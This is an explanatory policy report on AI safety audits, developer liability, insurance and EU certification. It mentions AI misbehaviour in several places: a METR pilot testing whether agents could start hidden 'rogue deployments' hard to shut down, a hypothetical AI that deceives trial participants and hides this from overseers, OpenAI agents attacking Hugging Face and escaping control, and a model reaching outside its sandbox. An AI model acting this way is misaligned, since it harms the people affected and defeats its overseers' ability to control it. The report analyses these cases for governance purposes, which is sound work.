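Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

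The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These statements do not settle who is right. A developer has good reason to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, and it will share less with evaluators if it expects leaks. But OpenAI's other employees may also be unable to tell who is right, and some may now tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. Clear written rules about what staff may discuss with evaluators would make that less likely. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for employees who reveal that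 a company has withheld evidence.

### Legal duties and a voluntary deadline

Illinois has the first US state law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. The state enacted it in July 2026, and the audits will be annual from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

California and New York rely on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that since January 2026, California has required developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and that its law protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. These duties should produce useful information, but only about incidents that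 the developer notices and recognises as serious, whereas an auditor can look for incidents the developer missed.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supported parts of the bill. The company had backed state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

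For now, the main federal arrangement is the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, promising among other things to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies agreed in December that by 31 December they would each hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

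The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might wait much longer for a finding.

### Money and access

Critics of private audits often start with who pays the auditor. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation, so Accenture has a large partnership to protect, however honest its evaluators are. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

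Gujarat's central fund is a good answer to this objection, and Brundage and colleagues would require AAL-3 auditors to be funded by someone other than the company they audit. Evaluators can also raise money elsewhere. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for dozens of AAL-2 audits, although the auditor would be independent only if its funders were too.

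Auditors also depend on developers for access, which a central fund cannot buy. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the pilot without METR telling the public.

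METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected this rule and some of its judgments. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These are modest compromises, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them. But they show why a legal duty to undergo audits would help even if nobody doubted the auditors' honesty, because a developer that cannot refuse an audit has less power to bargain over its terms.

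### Friendly auditors

Embedding auditors in a company creates a social version of the same conflict. In Krywko's article, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues that auditors who get a desk and join staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both have some professional interest in how companies arrange this work, since Chiodo says he has audited about 30 AI companies and Edwards directs a consultancy.

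Gyges, a newsletter writer, makes the objection about METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

METR's record is some evidence against complete capture. It told the public that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and later that Anthropic had plausibly passed a warning threshold. Both times, though, it agreed that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen how it would handle a finding that threatened an important product. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and several separate audit teams at higher levels.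 Rotation would help too, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works. Keeping auditors away from staff would solve the social problem but make the audit worse, since Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all.

### Redacted evidence

Amodei's proposal let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves such a right at the start has already given up on safety. Edwards expects commercial and political considerations to decide what the company removes.

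An early test was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

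That right makes the report more honest but doesn't give readers the missing evidence. METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even a careful outsider has to rely on METR's judgment where experts might disagree. In this case, readers' main reason for confidence is METR's reputation.

Some secrecy is still reasonable, because a developer that gave an evaluator its most valuable secrets would have to trust the evaluator's security as well as its discretion. In an August security update, METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

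Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. The regulator could then judge whether the redactions hid anything that changed the conclusion. This would answer much of Edwards's objection if the regulator employed people who could understand the evidence.

### Scarce experts and missing standards

Qualified auditors are hard to find. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because only someone with the same expertise can check each person's work. A team of six could not meet this standard at a company the size of Anthropic. It could still usefully examine a few questions closely, as METR did with automated research, but readers could conclude little about the subjects it left out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists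 for areas such as biology or computer security, which would let several audits share one expert. More money may not solve the shortage quickly. Anthropic and Accenture's planned $2 billion would pay for about 2,000 audits at $1 million each, far more than the handful of frontier developers could use.

The experts also lack an agreed standard to apply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules. But Anthropic, which would be audited, also concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

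A badly designed standard can be nearly useless. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A law on AI developers could fail in the same way if it required audits of one public model but not of the models a company uses internally.

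In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for standards. Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to act more like scientists than auditors, testing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could judge the quality of the investigators' work.

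The argument is persuasive for loss of control, where an auditor with a checklist might certify that a company had followed a procedure that nobody knew to be effective. It is less persuasive for simpler claims, because an auditor needs no new science to find a miscounted survey answer, a skipped test or a difference between the version customers use and the one in the safety case. Developers could submit to audits of these claims now, while researchers work out what a standard for loss of control should contain.

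## Liability and insurance for AI harm

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes and leaves the developer to work out how to prevent it. Unlike an audit, it doesn't depend on anyone finding a problem in advance. Insurance spreads the cost of that harm. It may also make harm rarer, because an insurer that pays for a model's failures has a reason to find out how likely they are.

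### How the prospect of paying leads to prevention

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dosing agent causes 20 serious overdoses a year, each doing $500,000 of harm. The vendor could prevent half of them with a monitoring system that costs $2 million a year. The system would prevent $5 million of harm a year, so a vendor that had to pay for every overdose would buy it, even if regulators didn't know such a system existed. But if only one patient in five sued and won, the system would save the vendor just $1 million a year, and the vendor wouldn't buy it.

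Courts apply two main liability rules. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its activity causes, no matter how careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples of activities that fall under strict liability because the law treats them as abnormally dangerous: blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

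*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Under these factors, the better choice for a dosing agent differs from the better choice for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

| Factor | Liability works better when | Dosing agent | Frontier catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the regulator | The vendor knows more | The developer knows more, but still too little |
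| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | Usually | No |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | Good for an overdose, poor for slight underdosing | Poor if nobody can trace an attack to the model |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts seldom have to act | Moderate | Small compared with the harm |

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation is always better, because regulators lack perfect information and companies discount harms they won't be sued for or couldn't pay for in full. Using both is generally better than using either alone.

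### Negligence or strict liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues for strict liability. Negligence law would require developers only to follow well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable models safe. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had followed those practices, so it would have a reason to look for new precautions. Courts also wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

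In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the standard for liability. AI models can benefit many people who never pay the developer, and strict liability would discourage some of those benefits along with the harms. A plaintiff who has to prove fault has to find out what the company knew, and publicity about that can deter a company more than damages do. Ramakrishnan adds that a court can find it negligent to release a model at all if the remaining risk is too large.

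So far, AI developers have argued that they were careful rather than that nobody could have prevented the harm. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed to release the chatbot he used despite objections from safety researchers. OpenAI responded that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

Negligence can be hard to prove, partly because many of the experts who could testify have worked for AI developers or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, a jury could infer negligence without expert evidence. That would bring negligence close to strict liability for obvious failures, so the choice between them would matter most for catastrophes.

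Neither rule would lead developers to fund enough safety research. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that such research is a public good, which liability alone cannot supply. A developer that discovers a better way to align models bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit.

### Harms larger than the developer's assets

A developer cannot pay out more than it owns. If a catastrophe does harm *H*, the developer has assets *A*, which are smaller than *H*, and a court would hold it liable with probability *s*, then the share of the expected harm that the developer bears is

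*s* × *A* / *H*.

If a catastrophe caused $1 trillion of harm, a developer with $100 billion in assets and an even chance of being held liable would pay, on average, 5% of the harm. (If instead half of the victims were certain to win, their claims would still exhaust the developer's assets, and it would pay 10%.) A $1 billion precaution that cut the chance of this catastrophe by one percentage point would prevent $10 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $500 million, so a developer that considered only its own losses would not take it.

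This gap matters a great deal if most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Weil makes that claim in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles the problem better than strict liability. His example is a developer with $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss.

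| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

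Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing after a catastrophe. The advanced programme then costs the developer $50 million in total, less than the $60 million for the basic one.

The same figures show the limits of negligence liability. If courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, and a self-interested developer would go back to the basic programme and accept the risk of bankruptcy. To get the most safety from this developer, courts would have to set a standard below the level society needs.

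A developer may also become more reckless once it has caused more harm than it can pay for, because it has little left to lose from a second disaster and might take large risks to escape insolvency. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection, and fears that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster towards superhuman AI. As one remedy, he suggests making directors personally liable for some catastrophes if the company had not hired independent investigators. The directors' own money would cover very little of the harm, but the fear of losing it might change their decisions.

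### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable one, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond what the victims lost, to reflect the larger risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble recruiting patients, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, each of whom loses $100,000, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

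0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer can pay $2 billion, whereas it could never have paid $1 trillion.

US courts would have to change their approach to make such an award. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs could prove in AI cases. The punitive damages here would also be 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil replies that some precedents allow higher ratios and that legislatures could change the rules on malice.

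The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2% risk. If the true figure were 0.02%, the right award would be $200 million instead of $2 billion, and no test can reliably tell those two risks apart. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and have to do it before seeing how the system fails. That is a good reply, although a regulator can require a cheap precaution without knowing which figure is right.

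The proposal depends on small harms happening first. If a system with this flaw had only a one in ten chance of causing a small harm that led to a lawsuit, a $2 billion award would make the developer expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to have the intended effect. Weil concedes that the approach works badly if such small harms are unlikely.

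Developers might also train away the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and wants awards to depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the larger risk. A court would therefore need to know whether fixing the small failures also makes a catastrophe less likely, a question alignment researchers have not settled.

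### Lawsuits and the evidence about risk

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's safety tests can help plaintiffs prove that its product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. A developer may even gain legally from a riskier kind of release. If anyone can download a model, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show that the attacker used it, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep logs of its use.

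This is a serious drawback, because outsiders depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier models. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that any change to liability law would fully solve the problem. In 2024, he thought regulation might be premature and tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should govern AI instead. He now thinks regulation before release is urgent because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

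Aviation handles near misses differently. *Liability's Blind Spot*, an article on healthcare AI, describes its "just culture", in which investigators concentrate on what went wrong and pilots who report mistakes candidly are not punished more for doing so. Weil's near-miss damages could discourage reporting, since a developer would stand to save billions of dollars by keeping a near miss quiet. A legislature could weaken this incentive by protecting employees who report problems and raising the damages for companies that conceal them.

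The same article argues that liability can at best make AI more trustworthy, but cannot make patients trust it. A passenger in a car with a known defect does not trust the car more because somebody would be liable for a crash. Liability might even reduce trust if patients suspect that a system gives the advice least likely to lead to a lawsuit instead of the best advice.

That matters to a hospital whose patients might refuse the dosing agent. But the car example leaves out what people who do not already know about a defect can learn from liability. A vendor that knew its agent was bad would lose money by promising to pay for every overdose, so a hospital can treat the promise as evidence of quality. The promise is weaker evidence if the vendor knows little about how well the agent works or might be unable to pay.

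### What insurers can add

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. A vendor whose insurer pays for every overdose has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

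Insurers can encourage care by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging riskier customers more, making safety practices a condition of cover, inspecting customers, and refusing to pay when a customer breaks the policy's terms. Premiums can also make customers pay for the risk of a rare disaster before it happens. A developer that bought $20 billion of cover against an event with a 1% annual chance would pay at least $200 million a year. Halving the risk would save it $100 million a year.

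Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting the information needed to set safety standards. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that regulators are not paid for performance. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to price risk accurately. If its premiums reflect real differences between AI agents, a hospital can use them as evidence when choosing which agent to buy.

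Insurance still depends on liability, because companies have little reason to insure against harms they will not have to pay for, as Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out to a California working group. Weil would also require developers to buy more cover as their models acquire more dangerous capabilities. A developer with neither an affordable policy nor enough capital of its own could not deploy its model, so the requirement would work much like a licence.

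Ordinary insurance depends on a history of losses, which AI lacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to handle driverless cars well because crashes are visible and frequent. They expect insurers to do much worse with AI agents that send money to the wrong place or help someone write malware, because many such incidents stay secret and the risks change quickly.

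Insurance also depends on losses being independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million claim. If the hospitals use different agents that fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never face more than 20. If they all use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average loss is the same, but few insurers could survive losing $10 billion in one year.

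Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, which would cover 2% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe. In 2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion claim from their own funds, that small AI start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to ask their investors for the money. So insurance would make smaller developers much better able to compensate victims, but would cover only a small share of the losses from the largest harms.

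### Evidence from cyber insurance and nuclear power

Critics of Ben-Shahar and Logue, including Abraham and Schwarcz, doubt that insurers often reduce harm in practice. Trout lists the critics' examples, which include insurers that charged too little in order to win customers and insurers that helped customers hide information or avoid liability through box-ticking.

Schwarcz and Wolff find this pattern in cyber insurance. Insurers usually assess a company's security with a questionnaire that misses important technical details, and competition discourages them from asking for more. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security may save nothing. After an attack, the lawyers that insurers supply sometimes keep investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs could use the record. As a result, insurers know less than they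 could about which safeguards work.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers' caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in) standard practice. Trout shows that cyber insurers have usually priced the risk well overall. In 2017, a year with two major global attacks, they paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. But an insurer can make a steady profit from badly protected customers as long as it charges them enough, so good pricing is weak evidence that insurance made anyone safer.

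Nuclear power is better evidence for Ben-Shahar and Logue's view. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required US reactor operators to carry insurance, and insurers formed a pool to provide it. The pool inspects each site and charges more for poor engineering. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private, so the insurers seem able to tell safer plants from riskier ones.

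The insurers also judged the overall risk better than the government's experts. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The latest official study, from 1975, had put it at once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of the insurers' caution may have been hindsight, because the official study came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

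This shows that a specialised insurer can assess rare disasters from little loss data. It is unclear how much the premiums improved safety, because federal inspectors were also putting pressure on the same plants. General insurers, by contrast, included terrorism in standard policies at no extra charge until the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers handle rare risks reasonably well once they recognise them, and fail badly with risks they have not thought of.

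For frontier AI, Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. Because they would share one another's losses, the developers would have a reason to check one another's safety. This seems much more promising than relying on general insurers, who would probably repeat their experience with cyber risk.

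Weil objects to copying the nuclear model too closely, because the Price-Anderson Act also limited operators' liability. Weil argues that engineers know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A legislature could answer this objection by requiring insurance without capping liability.

### Exclusions and new policies

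Most businesses that are insured against AI failures are covered unintentionally. Trout reported in late 2025 that few insurance policies mentioned AI, but that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the failures seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Those policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy was largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

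Insurers have since begun to withdraw even the accidental cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS objects that insurers are regulating AI by leaving the market instead of setting standards for it. A hospital should check whether its dosing vendor's policy has such an exclusion, because the vendor's promise to repay losses is worth much less without insurance.

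Some start-ups, by contrast, are helping to expand AI insurance. A post for the Institute for Law & AI lists four that offer dedicated AI cover or help insurers price it: the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Its author works for the first of these and leaves open whether insurers will spread good safety practices or mainly protect their customers from lawsuits.

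### Where the law stands

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over harm from a model still in testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls a July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to rights that a whole community shares.

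According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, after publicly disclosing only 27. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be only $400,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations probably matter more to the company.

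*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

Plaintiffs could also ask a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They might sue under California's law against unfair business practices, as the state has, and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

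An order to stop would work even against a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe. But a suit of this kind would require a judge to make an industry-wide decision that legislatures have not made. It could also discourage executives from voicing their warnings.

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, property damage or loss of data. Claimants must normally prove the defect, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim. A patient could therefore sue the vendor of a dosing agent, but the hospital would need a contract that covered its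 own losses. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate AI Liability Directive, as Tech Policy Press notes.

Even people who win in court may collect little from a start-up. Investors valued Character.AI, which offers AI companions, at about $1 billion in 2023, and families have since sued it over the deaths of young users. But a valuation reflects hopes of future profit, so a company may have much less than that available to pay damages. Trout notes that most of a small AI start-up's assets are intangibles, such as algorithms and brands, or the skills of staff, who can leave.

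Suppose a start-up once valued at $1 billion went bankrupt and a buyer paid $50 million for what was left. If successful claims came to $500 million, the sale would cover a tenth of them, and less if lenders had to be paid first.

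## Certification and approval before release

Families who win a lawsuit against a bankrupt start-up may recover only a fraction of what it owes them, which is a strong reason to check products before they can hurt anyone. One way is to certify that a product or its maker meets a standard. Where the law also requires approval, a company cannot sell the product until a regulator agrees.

### Products, management systems and approvals

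A hospital that is considering a dosing agent might see three kinds of document, each based on a different check.

| Document | What somebody checked | What the hospital learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certificate | One version of the agent, against a written standard | That version passed the standard's tests | Whether the tests resemble its own patients |
| Management-system certificate | The vendor's policies, responsibilities and records | The vendor has a process for finding and fixing problems | How often the agent gives a dangerous dose |
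| Approval before release | The evidence for one stated use | A regulator that could have refused found the evidence good enough | How the agent performs in other uses, or what the vendor hid |

China has an unusually concrete product standard for generative AI. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, report that developers need at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Users therefore learn something definite from a pass, but a model that barely passed would still answer one in 20 of the questions it should refuse. That rate might be tolerable for insults but far too high for instructions on making a pathogen.

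The best-known management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. To get a certificate, an organisation has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects, audit itself and correct what it finds. The standard sets no maximum error rate for any model. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 from the assurance company Schellman. A customer could not have learned from such a certificate that Claude Mythos 5 would reach outside its test sandbox far more often than Mythos 5.2, because it covers the organisation, which built both models.

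Such a certificate still has some value, because a vendor with no process for testing updates will probably miss the update that makes its agent worse. In *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps towards a robust AI*, Arai and Jankovic describe an expert group that recommends joint certificates covering both the management system and the product. For the dosing agent, an assessor could test the current version and confirm that the vendor repeats those tests before every update, which would give the hospital some reason to rely on next month's version.

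Approval before release requires the vendor to produce its evidence before it earns anything. The dosing agent needs FDA authorisation, so its vendor cannot sell it without trial results. A voluntary certificate puts much less pressure on a bad vendor, which can go without one and hope that customers do not ask for it.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act combines these approaches for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. The procedure is called conformity assessment, and it has four steps:

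1. **Standard.** The Act sets general requirements for matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. European standards bodies turn these into detailed technical standards. The law presumes that a company that follows an officially recognised standard has met the requirements the standard covers.
2. **Assessment.** The company, or an outside assessor called a notified body, checks the system against the requirements.
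3. **Mark.** The company signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which allows it to sell the system throughout the EU.
4. **Surveillance.** The company monitors the system in use and reports serious incidents. National authorities can investigate it and order it off the market.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, companies assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit. Companies that make biometric systems, such as face recognition, can also do so if they fully apply the recognised standards. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. AI in products already covered by their own safety laws goes through the assessment those laws require.

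A dosing agent would probably count as a medical device that a notified body must assess, in which case the body's identification number would appear beside the CE mark. A recruitment tool at the same hospital could carry the mark without a number, which would mean that the vendor had checked its own work, but few managers are likely to know the difference.

Even where the Act requires a notified body, the company can usually choose which one to hire, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could choose their auditors. The exception is that a public authority assesses biometric systems intended for the police, immigration and asylum authorities, or EU institutions.

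The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a system. If the system keeps learning after release, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This is a sensible compromise, since a notified body could hardly repeat its work every week. But retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways that nobody planned, and the company will often be the first to judge whether a change was substantial.

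### The postponed deadlines

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the change mainly to delays in finishing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Companies would have had to comply without knowing in detail what the rules required, at a much higher cost than lawmakers had expected.

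The delay supports the objection that institutions' grounds for approving a model come from technical work. Legislators wrote "accuracy" and "robustness" into a law in 2024, but assessors could not check for them consistently until engineers agreed on how to measure them.

Assessors also need time to qualify. A notified body may assess only the types of AI it has been designated for, and the EU has drawn up a new list of codes to define them. Existing assessors of products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, check AI requirements for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission ends about six months before the duties for AI in medical devices begin, so these assessors will need a full designation by then.

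Another provision could weaken the law for years. A company that lawfully sells a system before the relevant deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor that launched its dosing agent in July 2028 could therefore avoid an assessment that a competitor launching in September would need. The vendor would lose the exemption if it significantly redesigned the agent, which gives it a reason to put off improvements, including those that would make the agent safer.

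### What the Commission can already do about general-purpose models

The postponement does not affect the EU's powers over general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

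These powers fall short of approval before release, because a developer does not need the European Commission's permission to launch a model. The Commission says its first tool will be "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This could produce safeguards faster than a long dispute would, but the public may learn what a developer promised without learning how dangerous the model was.

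When a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the law requires an outside assessment, the Commission itself will usually be responsible for assessing the system before it goes on sale. In those cases, the developer will not be able to choose a lenient assessor.

### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the United States should regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Anthropic had supported laws that only required developers to disclose information, because it was unclear what form the dangers would take. Amodei thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have made the cybersecurity dangers clear, and that biological risks may soon follow.

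Under this proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could then block a model's release, or reverse it, if the risks were unacceptable.

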